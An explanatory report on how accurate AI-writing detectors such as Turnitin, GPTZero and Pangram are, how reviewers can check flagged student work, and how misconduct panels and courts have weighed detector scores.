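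None of the six independent tests includes Turnitin, so most of its accuracy figures come from the company itself. In 2024, Turnitin reported that its second detector caught 91% of 2,970 documents that contained AI writing and falsely flagged about half a percent of papers from before 2019. The company also cites three outside studies, including Weber-Wulff and colleagues (2023), in which it says its detector produced no false positives. Those studies tested the first detector, which Turnitin replaced in December 2023. Turnitin changed its English detector again in October 2026, so none of these results come from the version that reviewers now use.

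*AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a test on 160 genuine student assignments, all of which got an AI score of zero. By the same reasoning as before, this result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.9%.

### Writers of English as a second language

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. The same detectors were far more accurate on essays by American pupils writing in their first language, as Do notes.

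One explanation for the gap is that many detectors treated predictable text, which has low perplexity, as a sign of AI. People who write carefully in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns, which makes their sentences more predictable.

Turnitin got a very different result for its own detector when it compared the false positive rates for the two groups, using about 9,000 human-written essays combined from three collections.

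| Turnitin detector | English learners | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| First, April 2023 | 1.35% | 1.30% |
| Second, December 2023 | 0.86% | 0.87% |

Turnitin found no statistically significant difference for either version. The sample is too small for a difference of 0.01 percentage points to prove equal treatment. If the two groups were equally large, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.4 points, so the true rates could be, for example, 1.05% and 0.67%. The test does rule out a gap anywhere near as large as the one Liang and colleagues found.

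Several things could explain why the results are so far apart:

- Several of the seven detectors relied on perplexity, whereas Turnitin's classifier learned from examples that, the company says, included second-language writers. It could learn from them that plain, predictable prose is often human.
- Turnitin's 20% cutoff keeps a few false highlights from producing a flag.
- The essays were different, and Turnitin tested only its own product.

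A later check of two other current tools supports the more favorable picture. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants, or among those who had taken TOEFL or the similar IELTS. But there were few errors to compare. GPTZero wrongly flagged only about 30 applicants (0.8%). Applicants to a competitive master's program may also write more fluent English than many first-year undergraduates.

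The same study shows why the nationality of flagged students can't establish today whether a detector is biased. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay by 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. It had shown no such gap on the older essays, so the difference probably reflects greater AI use among international applicants. Without the older essays for comparison, the gap could easily have been mistaken for bias.

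In an August 2026 article, Do treats the 2023 result as describing detectors in general. The newer tests do not support that generalization for Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram. They provide no evidence about the many free detectors online, some of which may still depend on perplexity.

### Formulaic writing and neurodivergent students

Formulaic writing does not seem to attract false flags from current versions of Pangram and GPTZero. Abstracts are a reasonable test of this because they follow strict conventions. Nakajima and Mizuno's single error in 5,000 came from this genre, and neither tool flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in Karr and colleagues' test. On a benchmark of peer reviews that Huang and colleagues also used, GPTZero flagged 1.0% of the human reviews and Pangram 3.0 flagged none. Originality.ai made most of its errors on much freer writing, wrongly flagging 10%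 of the fiction in Epoch AI's test but only 1% of the blog posts and scientific passages.

Karr and colleagues nevertheless warn institutions to expect more flags outside science and technology. They base this on abstracts from 2023 to 2025, where Pangram and GPTZero gave these results:

| Discipline | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% |
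| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% |

Nobody knows which of these authors used AI. If Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of all human writing in political science and theology, it would have flagged about 38 of the 152 older abstracts from those fields. It flagged none, so AI use is a more likely explanation for the flags than a tendency to misclassify human writing in those fields. Karr and colleagues also found higher scores for texts with more long words and academic vocabulary. But they calculated this from human abstracts and AI rewrites together, so the pattern may partly reflect how models write.

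None of these tests recorded whether a writer was autistic, dyslexic or otherwise neurodivergent, and a low overall false-flag rate could hide a higher rate for these students. If 2% of students had a writing style that was falsely flagged 5% of the time, they would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. A reviewer therefore can't use the average to dismiss a neurodivergent student's objection, although there is not yet a measured bias in these tools to support it.

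### Short passages

Huang and colleagues measured recall at different passage lengths, with each detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1%. In passages under 100 words, their own detectors, trained on mathematical papers, caught more than 80% of AI-written proofs and 88% of AI-written prose. Pangram 4's recall depended much more on length and was especially low on short passages.

This matters for reflections, short answers and discussion posts. Turnitin does not accept texts under 300 words, but other tools may. The headline results come mostly from longer texts, such as Epoch AI's 500-word passages. Even a 100-word passage contains about five sentences as long as those in the sewer essay, so none of these figures measures how well a detector judges a single sentence.

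### Models newer than the detector

Developers can train a detector only on text from models that already exist. To see how detectors perform on newer models, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own on rewrites by each company's earlier models and tested them on rewrites by that company's next model. The false positive rate was 1% throughout.

The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 new models, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Accuracy fell sharply at these two releases rather than declining steadily over time. A detector trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward.

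Those two models' vocabulary also shifted the most from their predecessors'. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies of every pair of models on a scale from 0, for identical frequencies, to 1, for no words in common. The further apart two models were, the worse a detector trained on one tended to do on text from the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85.

Retraining helps but has a cost. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 models at once:

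- They ran 23 separate detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites on average but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts.
- They trained one detector on rewrites by all 23 models. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Those trained on the three latest OpenAI models in the study caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A company that updates its detector for new chatbots must therefore keep testing it on old ones, which some students may still use.

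Commercial detectors have also missed much of the text from newer models. Turnitin's first detector, built mainly around GPT-3.5, caught 39.7% of documents by GPT-4, and its second caught 76.8%. More recently, Huang and colleagues tested Pangram 4 on about 100 prose passages each from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which were released while they were preparing their paper. Pangram 4 labeled 21% of the GPT-6 Astra passages and 22% of the Claude Opus 5.5 passages as AI or mixed, compared with 69% for five earlier models.

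These passages were hard cases because the models were given the rest of a mathematical paper and had to match its style. Pangram 4 may well catch a far larger share of ordinary essays by the same models. Still, recall dropped from 69% to about 21% under the same procedure, so the change of model is the most likely cause. Any recall figure for a detector should come with a list of the models tested, and a reviewer can't assume that the list includes the chatbot a student used.

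### Reworded AI text

Software that rewords AI text can greatly reduce the share of it that detectors catch. After Karr and colleagues put AI-written abstracts through one commercial rewording service, Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero caught at most 4% of them. The researchers did not check whether the reworded abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some might have been unfit to submit.

Detector companies train their products to catch text altered by rewording services. Turnitin's first detector caught 51.7% of 1,768 reworded AI documents, and its second caught 78.3%. Pangram says its newest version catches 98.83% across 13 rewording tools (The Decoder, 2026). Karr and colleagues tested an older version of Pangram against only one service, so their results don't contradict the company's figure, which outside researchers have yet to confirm.

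A low score is weak evidence that a student wrote the essay. The scores can also lead to false accusations against some students while missing others who submitted generated essays. A student who openly uses a chatbot to polish a draft, for example, may get a higher score than one who disguises a generated essay.

### What companies have measured for single sentences

All the independent tests above were of whole documents or passages, so they don't measure how often individual sentences are highlighted correctly. The sentence-level results on MOSAIC come from research detectors and not from commercial tools.

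Turnitin has published the most about the accuracy of sentence-level scores. On its 2,970 test documents, its second detector flagged 95.1% of AI sentences. On reworded AI text, it flagged 85.2%, while the first detector flagged 45.6%. Turnitin measured its rate of wrongly flagged sentences, about a third of one percent, on papers with no AI writing.

Adam and colleagues trained GPTZero to score sentences, but they compared it with other companies' tools using its classification of whole documents. Glickenhaus and colleagues report that Pangram 4 is better than its predecessor at finding the boundaries between human and AI passages and at detecting AI text interleaved with human writing.

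If a chatbot wrote 11 of the 40 sentences in the sewer essay, Turnitin's second detector would, at the company's published rates, miss about 0.5 of those 11 sentences on average and wrongly highlight about 0.1 of the student's 29. The false-highlight estimate is almost certainly too low, because some of the student's sentences are next to AI text, where more than half of Turnitin's false highlights occurred in 2023.

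## How a reviewer reads the highlights against a submission

Any single highlight may be wrong, so highlights are most useful for choosing which passages to check by other means. Chechitelli similarly advises treating highlighted sentences in Turnitin's reports as "areas of interest" and using them "to initiate a conversation, not to draw a conclusion".

Turnitin, several universities and recent research each supply part of a procedure for doing this. Combined, the steps are:

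1. Mark the work before opening the AI report.
2. Check what the tool's number means and which text the tool left out.
3. Look at where the highlights fall.
4. Check the references and claims in those passages.
5. Compare their style with the rest of the submission.
6. Look at earlier work, drafts and the version history.
7. Ask the student about specific passages.

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that institutions should agree on how to use detectors and not leave it to each instructor. Otherwise, two students with similar reports could face very different checks.

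### Marking the work before opening the report

Seeing a detector's report first may change how a teacher reads an essay. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper on online education. Each teacher first saw a report from an invented detector, which put the AI content at either 7% or 87%. For about half the teachers, four conventional but faultless sentences also appeared in red, with wording that suggested they needed review.

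| Report | Mark out of 100 | Rating for language, 1 to 7 | Willingness to intervene, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no red sentences | 73.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 7%, red sentences | 71.9 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 87%, no red sentences | 60.6 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 87%, red sentences | 51.6 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

The higher figure lowered the mark by about 13 points, and highlighting sentences in red lowered it by another nine. When the figure was 7%, the red sentences had no clear effect on the mark but lowered the rating for language. "Intervening" meant requiring a revision, reminding the student of the rules or asking how they had written the paper.

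A teacher who sees an AI-detection score of 87% has some reason to suspect AI. But the paper's wording and argument were the same in all four groups, so the detection report caused the lower ratings for language and logical structure.

The effect may be smaller in practice because the two percentages were far apart, the teachers knew nothing about the student, and only 16 of them had used an AI detector or AI plagiarism checker. Du and colleagues also used only one paper. They always combined the red text with the wording about review, so they could not measure the effect of colour alone. Turnitin would not have highlighted anything at a score of 7%.

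The experiment does not show whether highlights help teachers reach the correct verdict. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) reports that GLTR, an older tool that colours each word by how highly a language model ranked it, raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. Those readers were judging text from much weaker models, and the tool could not give them confidence that a text was human-written. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of current detectors' highlights with teachers.

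Labels can affect marks even without a detector. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred texts labeled as human-written to identical texts labeled as AI-generated, even when the labels were wrong. *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, an article in The Educator, reports an experiment in which 1,300 teachers reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong grade. The teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if they believed AI had produced it.

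Du and colleagues suggest that teachers finish judging the quality of the work before they look at the AI report. A teacher who marks in Turnitin's viewer may find this difficult, because the percentage appears in a box beside the paper. Reading a downloaded copy first avoids the problem.

### What the number covers

After marking the work, the reviewer opens the report and checks what its score measures. The vendor's current guide is the best source for this, because university guides can be wrong. For example, UW-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection* describes the score as an average over segments of text, whereas Turnitin calculates it as the percentage of sentences above a threshold.

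The reviewer then looks for text that the detector did not evaluate. Turnitin's guides don't mention any special marking for such text, so an unmarked list or table may look the same as a paragraph that the detector classified as human-written.

The detector may also miss text from some newer chatbots. Turnitin publishes a list of the models whose English text it can detect, and the newest date from March 2026. The list does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Turnitin may still detect some of their text, but a student who used one of them could get a report with few highlights or none.

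If the student also submitted a draft, its score may differ from the final version's for reasons unrelated to the student. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that a draft submitted before a detector update and a final version submitted after it might score differently. In a question-and-answer thread run by Turnitin (2025), a teacher described an essay that the detector did not flag at first. The student's second version, with only small changes to grammar, formatting and references, scored 73%. Turnitin's staff did not explain the jump. To compare the two versions fairly, the reviewer would need to run both through the same version of the detector.

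The reviewer should also reread the assignment's rules on AI. Florida State University tells instructors to check whether their expectations were missing, unclear or open to interpretation. The University of Liverpool's 2023 *Guidance for using the AI detection tool in Turnitin* adds that some students use Grammarly or the paraphrasing tool QuillBot as a "reasonable adjustment", an arrangement that removes a disadvantage, usually one caused by a disability. A highlight in those students' work might reflect permitted help.

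### Where the highlights fall

Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* describes a bar that shows where the highlights are in the document and lets the reviewer jump to a passage by selecting its highlight. This step suits tools that highlight sentences they classify as AI-written. It works differently for GPTZero's Advanced Scan, whose colours show how each sentence affected the document result.

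A long unbroken block of highlighted text is usually the best place to start, because it gives the detector more evidence than an isolated sentence does. Detectors often misplace the edges of a block, so the reviewer should also read a few sentences on either side.

When highlights are scattered, the reviewer should look closely at the kinds of sentences highlighted. Turnitin says that its false positives can include repetitive text, text with little variation in structure, and paraphrases that add no new ideas. Definitions, descriptions of methods and general introductions are often written this way. The University of Melbourne asks staff to consider whether the discipline or the assignment calls for formulaic writing, and whether the student normally writes that way.

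A teacher in Turnitin's 2025 thread described two essays. A chemistry essay scored 69% and still scored 63% after revision. An English essay scored about 30%, but the detector no longer flagged it after the student put more of their own voice into the introduction and conclusion. A Turnitin product director replied that the detector can mistake highly structured writing with precise terminology for AI text. However, nobody established who had written either essay, and formulaic abstracts rarely caused false flags in tests of Pangram and GPTZero. Formulaic wording is therefore a possible explanation for a highlight, but one the reviewer still has to check.

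Counting the highlights adds little, because one formulaic passage can cause several of them and false highlights tend to cluster in the same essays. Quoting a highlighted sentence doesn't prove anything either. In the same thread, a Turnitin scientist explained that the model combines many small signals across a chunk of text, and that no single signal is evidence of AI writing. If a reviewer shows a student one sentence and asks why it looks machine-written, neither of them can know the answer.

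An unmarked sentence is not necessarily human-written, since the detector may have missed it or never evaluated it. A few unmarked passages are worth checking in the same way as the highlighted ones, which also gives the reviewer a basis for comparison.

### References and claims

A false reference is stronger evidence than a highlight because the reviewer and the student can both look it up. Liverpool's first question for markers is whether the referencing is accurate. *Guidance for Faculty on Addressing AI-Related Academic Integrity Issues*, from Harvard's Bok Center, includes invented sources and quotations among the useful signs of AI use but classes AI checkers as unreliable.

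For each reference in a highlighted passage, the reviewer can check the following:

- The work exists, with the stated author, title and year.
- The cited page exists, and any quotation appears on it.
- The source supports the claim that the student attaches to it.

A reference to a book that does not exist is hard to explain as a misreading, although the student could have copied it from an unreliable website. A wrong page number may be an ordinary slip. If the unhighlighted passages contain just as many reference errors, careless referencing is a more likely explanation than a chatbot having written only the highlighted part.

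A submission can have correct references and still contain AI text. According to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, chatbots invent fewer references now that they can search the web. A reviewer who only confirms that each source exists may therefore miss AI text. Reading the sources takes longer but can reveal that one does not support the claim it is cited for.

### Style, and how well people recognize AI writing

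Liverpool also asks markers whether the highlighted section has the same voice as the rest of the work, whether it contains any critical analysis and whether it is vague or off topic. These are reasonable questions, but teachers often overestimate how well they can recognize AI writing.

In a 2023 test by Waltzer, Cox and colleagues, 69 high school teachers read pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT, and picked out the ChatGPT essay 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a 2025 study by Fiedler and Döpke, summarized in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-generated academic excerpts and 64% of human-written ones. *Harnessing AI in Secondary Education to Enhance Writing Competence* (2024) describes two studies in which experienced teachers did only slightly better than novices, and both groups were overconfident.

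Markers' confidence was also a poor guide to authorship in *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (2024). Half of the essays were human-written, as were a third of those that markers rated "Definitely AI". The markers were more likely to suspect an essay if it contained em dashes or numbered points, which many people also use.

Markers who are not looking for AI may miss nearly all of it. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, researchers secretly submitted AI-written answers to exams in five university modules. Markers raised concerns about only four of the 63 submissions and mentioned AI in two of those.

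Readers in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* could also answer that a text was a mixture of human and AI writing. They were correct in 5 of 30 ratings of human-written text and 3 of 30 ratings of text written entirely by AI. They were correct 17% to 30% of the time on text that AI had edited or written from bullet points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their ratings showed no agreement with those of three detection tools.

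People who often use chatbots for writing can be much better at recognizing AI text than people who don't. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to read articles from American newspapers and magazines, mixed with AI-generated articles that had the same titles. Four never used chatbots or did not use them for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing, but their average confidence was about 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used chatbots for writing, caught 93% of the AI articles and flagged about 4% of the human ones.

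These five then read four more batches, for a total of 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong only once, when it missed an AI article. The table shows the share of AI articles caught in each batch by the majority vote, one member of the group and two detectors as they stood at the time. The "humanized" articles came from a model told to avoid the signs the readers looked for.

| Source of the AI articles | Majority vote | One of the five readers | Pangram | GPTZero |
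|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17% | 100% | 77% |
| o1-pro, humanized | 100% | 0% | 90% | 47% |

One of the five readers, shown in the third column, took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro used both. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch as AI-written. So a single teacher, even one with plenty of chatbot experience, is less reliable than the group's vote.

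In their explanations, inexperienced readers treated any unusual word or neutral tone as suspicious, while experienced readers knew which words chatbots overused and also noticed predictable sentence patterns and quotations that all sounded alike. Vocabulary still sometimes misled the experienced readers, usually when a human journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

The articles were professional journalism, so the results may not hold for student essays. The models date from 2024, and familiarity with one chatbot's writing does not always help a reader detect another's. For example, one reader, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's.

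Admissions staff fell between the two groups in the study by Isley and colleagues. GPTZero's classification matched the staff's judgment for about 68% of the essays they thought were probably AI-written and about 70% of those they thought were probably human-written. Essays that staff considered "very likely" to be AI-written received much lower scores.

A reviewer who has already seen the highlights can't count their own impression that a passage sounds like a chatbot as independent support for the highlights. It would be better to give an unmarked copy to two or three colleagues who often use chatbots and ask each of them separately which passages seem out of place. The reviewer should then note specific features, such as a sudden change in spelling or unexplained terms from outside the course. Harvard's Bok Center warns that particular sentence structures, punctuation or formatting are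 not necessarily enough evidence on their own.

### Earlier work, drafts and version history

The University of Minnesota's *Scholastic Dishonesty Involving GenAI* advises instructors to collect excerpts from the student's previous work before a meeting. Supervised work is the most useful comparison, because the student probably wrote it without a chatbot. The Bok Center gives the example of a student who shows mastery of a subject in an assignment but not in a class test soon afterward.

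Unsupervised essays are harder to interpret. In Turnitin's 2025 thread, a university adviser who helps staff with such cases pointed out that a consistent style may mean the student used AI consistently. A sudden change in style may reflect a new kind of assignment.

Drafts and version histories can show how a passage was produced. Barshay's *It's easy to fool ChatGPT detectors* (2023) describes how to check the history that Google Docs saves every few minutes. A normal history shows typos and revised sentences, while a copied essay may appear all at once. Barshay also notes that checking dozens of essays this way would take a teacher far too long. Highlights help because the reviewer can go straight to the point in the history where a highlighted passage first appeared.

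A large paste needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove AI use, because the student may have written the text in another program. Total editing time can mislead for the same reason. The adviser in Turnitin's thread had begun to ignore editing times of up to two minutes, because a student might spend hours on an essay in Word online and then download a new copy just before submitting it.

A long editing time does not rule out AI either. The adviser often took it to mean that the student had put in real effort but had accepted AI rewrites from Grammarly, perhaps without realizing they had used AI. A student could also build up editing time by retyping a chatbot's answer. False starts, reordered paragraphs and abandoned ideas are better evidence than editing time that the student composed the text.

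Turnitin sells a writing space, Clarity, that records how a student writes a document. UCLA's *Turnitin Clarity Enhancement* describes a playback of the document's history and a report that marks pasted text. In August 2026, Turnitin added timestamps for each writing session. The recording exists only if the teacher set the assignment in Clarity from the start, so it can't help with an essay the student wrote elsewhere.

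Missing drafts are weak evidence unless the course required students to keep them. Many people write over the same file, and some programs save no history.

### Asking the student about specific passages

Oklahoma State University's *AI Misuse* recommends that the instructor speak with the student privately, point out the parts that seem unusual and ask about the process and reasoning behind them, without making an accusation. Chechitelli suggests asking what the essay is about, how the student wrote it and what its main ideas are. Liverpool reminds staff that the student may not know the AI score, so opening the meeting with a percentage could come as a shock.

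Questions about content work better than questions about highlights. For the sewer essay, the teacher could ask how the student found a particular source, what a technical term means or why one explanation comes before another. Also asking about an unmarked passage helps the teacher tell whether the student can't explain one section or is nervous throughout.

According to the University of Minnesota's *Hard Conversations*, students who know almost nothing about part of their text, or can't describe how they wrote it, have probably relied too much on an outside source. That source could be a chatbot, a website, a friend or a paid writer. Good answers don't prove the student wrote the text, because a student can study a chatbot's text before the meeting. The university tells staff to record the student's answers carefully.

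If doubts remain, Oklahoma State suggests that the student redo the work under supervision, for example in an oral exam. This tests what the student knows now, which may differ from what they knew when they submitted the essay.

Turnitin's staff also recommend asking the whole class for a short reflection after every assignment. The reflections give the teacher something to refer to in a later conversation, and a student won't take a routine request as an accusation.

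### Two invented cases

The first case is the sewer essay from the running example. The second is a classmate's 40-sentence report comparing cholera deaths in two London districts before and after the sewers opened.

| Check | Sewer essay | Cholera report |
|---|---|---|
| Document figure | 35% | 40% |
| Highlights | A block of eleven sentences and three isolated ones | Sixteen sentences in the introduction, definitions and methods |
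| References | Three of the four in the block are wrong | All correct |
| Drafts | None, although the course required them | Full version history |
| Questions | The student can't explain the highlighted section | The student explains every section |

The teacher marks the sewer essay before opening the report and notes that the section on how the sewers worked never mentions the course reading. The report then shows a solid block of highlights in that section, at sentences 15 to 25. The teacher sets aside the isolated highlights at sentences 1, 31 and 40, and looks up the four references in the block.

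One citation is to a book that does not appear in any library catalogue. Another is to a real article about cholera in Hamburg, which does not mention the London pumping stations the student cites it for. A third gives a page number beyond the end of the book. The teacher also checks the sentences on either side of the block, since unmarked sentences may have the same problems, and finds that sentence 26, which has no highlight, cites the same nonexistent book.

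In the meeting, the student discusses the background and the argument with ease but can't say what an intercepting sewer is or where the missing book came from. The false references and the student's answers would raise serious concerns even without the AI report, but they do not prove a chatbot wrote the section, since a bought essay could contain the same errors. The teacher's notes should list each false reference and each answer. Adding "Turnitin highlighted sentence 19" would give the student nothing to check or respond to.

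The cholera report has a higher percentage and more highlights, so a teacher who relied on these numbers would investigate it first. Four of the highlighted sentences introduce public health in general terms. Five define terms such as "mortality rate", and seven describe, in wording close to the course's methods handout, how the student took figures from death registers.

The version history covers eleven sessions over two weeks. The student rewrote the second sentence of the introduction four times and moved the methods section twice. The student pasted in two of the definitions together, and explains this by showing the lecture notes they came from, which the report cites. When the teacher asks why the comparison leaves out one year, the student describes a gap in the registers.

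The teacher has found no sign of AI use apart from the highlights, so the original mark stands. The student could have typed out a chatbot's text from another window, but someone copying finished prose would have little reason to rewrite the same sentence four times.

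## What weight a score can carry in a misconduct case

A misconduct panel has to decide whether a student broke a rule, and an AI score bears on only part of that question. A panel that relies mainly on the score reasons like this:

1. The detector gave the submission a high score.
2. It seldom gives human writing a high score.
3. Therefore this student probably used AI.
4. The rules did not allow that use.
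5. Therefore the student committed misconduct.

### Testing the argument

The score itself is rarely in dispute because the university can run the file again, although an updated detector may give a different figure. It can be less clear which passages the score covers. A Turnitin score of 40% leaves most sentences unflagged, so the university should specify in the allegation which passages it thinks AI wrote. The *Casework note* on AI from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints about universities in England and Wales, recommends this.

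A student can object that the detector's false positive rate was measured on other people's writing, and perhaps with an older version of the software. The best reply is that the leading detectors flagged almost no human writing in recent tests, and that the newer tests found no clear bias against second-language writers. This answers the general complaint that detectors don't work, but it is a weaker answer to a student whose own writing the detector has wrongly flagged before. A panel could check for this problem by running work the student wrote under supervision through the same detector. If the detector flags that work too, its low average error rate is a poor guide to how often it wrongly flags this student's writing.

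The third step also depends on the base rate. In the earlier example, where AI wrote 2% of essays, people wrote 35% of the flagged ones. The panel needs the rate of prohibited AI use on this assignment, which it seldom knows. To argue that AI use is now far more common, a university might point to *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026), which cites Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of Australian tertiary submissions from October 2025 to April 2026 used some form of AI. That figure comes from Turnitin itself and could include permitted use.

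Even when AI use is common, a panel that looks only at the score can find against innocent students. In the earlier example where AI wrote 10% of 1,000 essays, nine of the 99 flagged essays were human-written, so each flagged student had a 91% chance of having submitted AI text. The panel would find against all 99, and nothing in the files would distinguish the nine innocent students from the rest.

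Witnesses and documents also mislead panels sometimes, but an innocent student can question a witness or look up a disputed reference, and so has some way of exposing the error. The nine students would need evidence from outside the report to do so. The score isn't worthless, but this difference is a strong reason to require evidence about the particular student as well.

A correct score also does not show who used the tool. A tutor or friend may have rewritten the essay with a chatbot. The university can reply that students are responsible for what they submit, but that is a different allegation. The OIA's *Academic misconduct tips for providers* warns that changing the case partway through can be unfair, especially if the student gets no chance to answer the new allegation.

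A detector can't show whether the rules allowed a student's use of AI. *Academic standards, misconduct and regulation* (2026), prepared for a London event with regulators, gives the hypothetical case of a student with dyslexia whose disability allowance pays for assistive software. The university would have to show that its rules prohibited what this student did, even if those rules apply regardless of intent. The OIA also expects universities to make clear to students which uses are acceptable.

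### How sure a panel must be

Universities in England and Wales commonly decide misconduct cases on the "balance of probabilities", which requires that the misconduct more likely than not took place. American universities often call the same standard a "preponderance of the evidence". The criminal standard, "beyond reasonable doubt", is much stricter, and American law also has a standard between the two, "clear and convincing evidence".

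Some universities have used the criminal standard of proof. The University of Cambridge applied it to student discipline until a review proposed changing to the civil standard. But the OIA explains that the Health and Social Care Act 2008 requires English universities to use the civil standard when deciding whether students training in professions such as nursing are fit to practise.

If "more likely than not" meant any probability above 50%, the score alone would meet that standard in both examples above, where the probabilities are 65% and 91%. A panel applying that rule would be wrong about one flagged student in three in the first example and one in eleven in the second, error rates far too high for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

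The OIA says that a decision under the civil standard must rest on evidence, and that the standard is "higher than simply believing that something is likely to have happened". A panel also could not calculate the probability that a student had used AI without guessing how many students had done so.

The university also has the burden of proof. Students may offer notes and drafts in their defense, but the OIA says they do not have to prove that they did nothing wrong. A panel that finds misconduct because the score is high and the student has no drafts has wrongly put the burden on the student, unless the course required students to keep drafts.

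### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. The professor gave it a zero and reported Newby, who had to attend a plagiarism workshop. According to Newsday, the accusation also described the essay as "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby, who has autism, had worked on the essay with a tutor from a university support program. He denied using AI to write it, and his parents ran it through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

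In January 2026, a state judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, gave these reasons:

- The professor had undermined the accusation in a later email, which said he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. He encouraged Newby to tell the office again that the essay was not written with AI.
- Newby did not have the adviser of his choice that Adelphi's code promised.
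- The integrity officer did not consider the results from the other two detectors.
- The same officer issued the finding and decided the appeal.

A New York court that reviews a private university's discipline asks whether the university acted rationally and substantially followed its own rules. Marber did not decide whether Turnitin was accurate or whether Newby had used AI, so the ruling does not prevent universities from using Turnitin's score as evidence. Adelphi was at fault for not weighing the two 0% results at all, but the ruling does not establish that those results were right, since detectors can miss AI text.

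### Haishan Yang and the University of Minnesota

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, over an August 2024 exam that prohibited AI tools. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the four graders suspected Yang had used AI. One faculty member gave the exam questions to an AI program and found its answers comparable to Yang's. The hearing record also included an AI-probability score, which the opinion piece *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (Minding the Campus, 2025) attributes to GPTZero.

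According to *Order of Dismissal* (McKenzie, 2025), the panel voted five to zero against Yang on the preponderance standard. It cited irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses, inconsistencies in Yang's testimony and the graders' ability to recognize AI writing, and did not rely on the detector.

Yang challenged the expulsion in several courts. A federal court dismissed one suit in October 2025. LCW's *Federal court upholds university’s disciplinary process in AI misconduct case* explains that Yang had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full opportunity to present evidence and an appeal. In February 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion because substantial evidence supported the panel's finding. The court also rejected the argument that admitting the AI-probability score had broken the university's procedures.

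Because the panel had set the score aside, the appeal court did not have to decide how much a score can prove. Some of the evidence the panel used instead has similar weaknesses. Individual teachers often misjudge who wrote a text, and a person's answer to an exam question may resemble a chatbot's simply because both answer the same question. The irrelevant sources and the inconsistent testimony are better evidence, because Yang could see exactly what they were and respond to them.

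### Complaints to the ombudsman in England and Wales

In July 2025, the OIA published six case summaries under the title *AI and academic misconduct*. Five concern students accused of using AI. "Justified" means the OIA upheld the student's complaint. A viva is an oral exam on the submitted work.

| Student | Detector result | Other evidence | OIA outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student, essay | Flagged | Comparison with earlier essays; the student's plans and notes | Justified | The panel did not properly consider the student's evidence or share all the comparison essays |
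| International student, coursework | "Substantial amounts" of AI text | Poor viva | Justified | The university shared no evidence before the viva and ignored the student's point about Grammarly |
| International student, module assignment | "High percentage" | Viva; help from another person | Partly Justified | The panel misreported the viva and did not show what proved AI use |
| Postgraduate, essay | "High proportion" | Invented references; the student's drafts and corrected sources | Settled | The university did not explain why it rejected the student's evidence |
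| Student, dissertation | None mentioned | Admission in the viva; draft notes | Not Justified | The rules were clear and the process was fair |

None of these outcomes depended on whether the detector was right. In the module assignment case, the OIA criticized the university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native English speakers, but did not find that it was. A university that had looked at the newer tests and explained its conclusion might have satisfied the OIA on this point.

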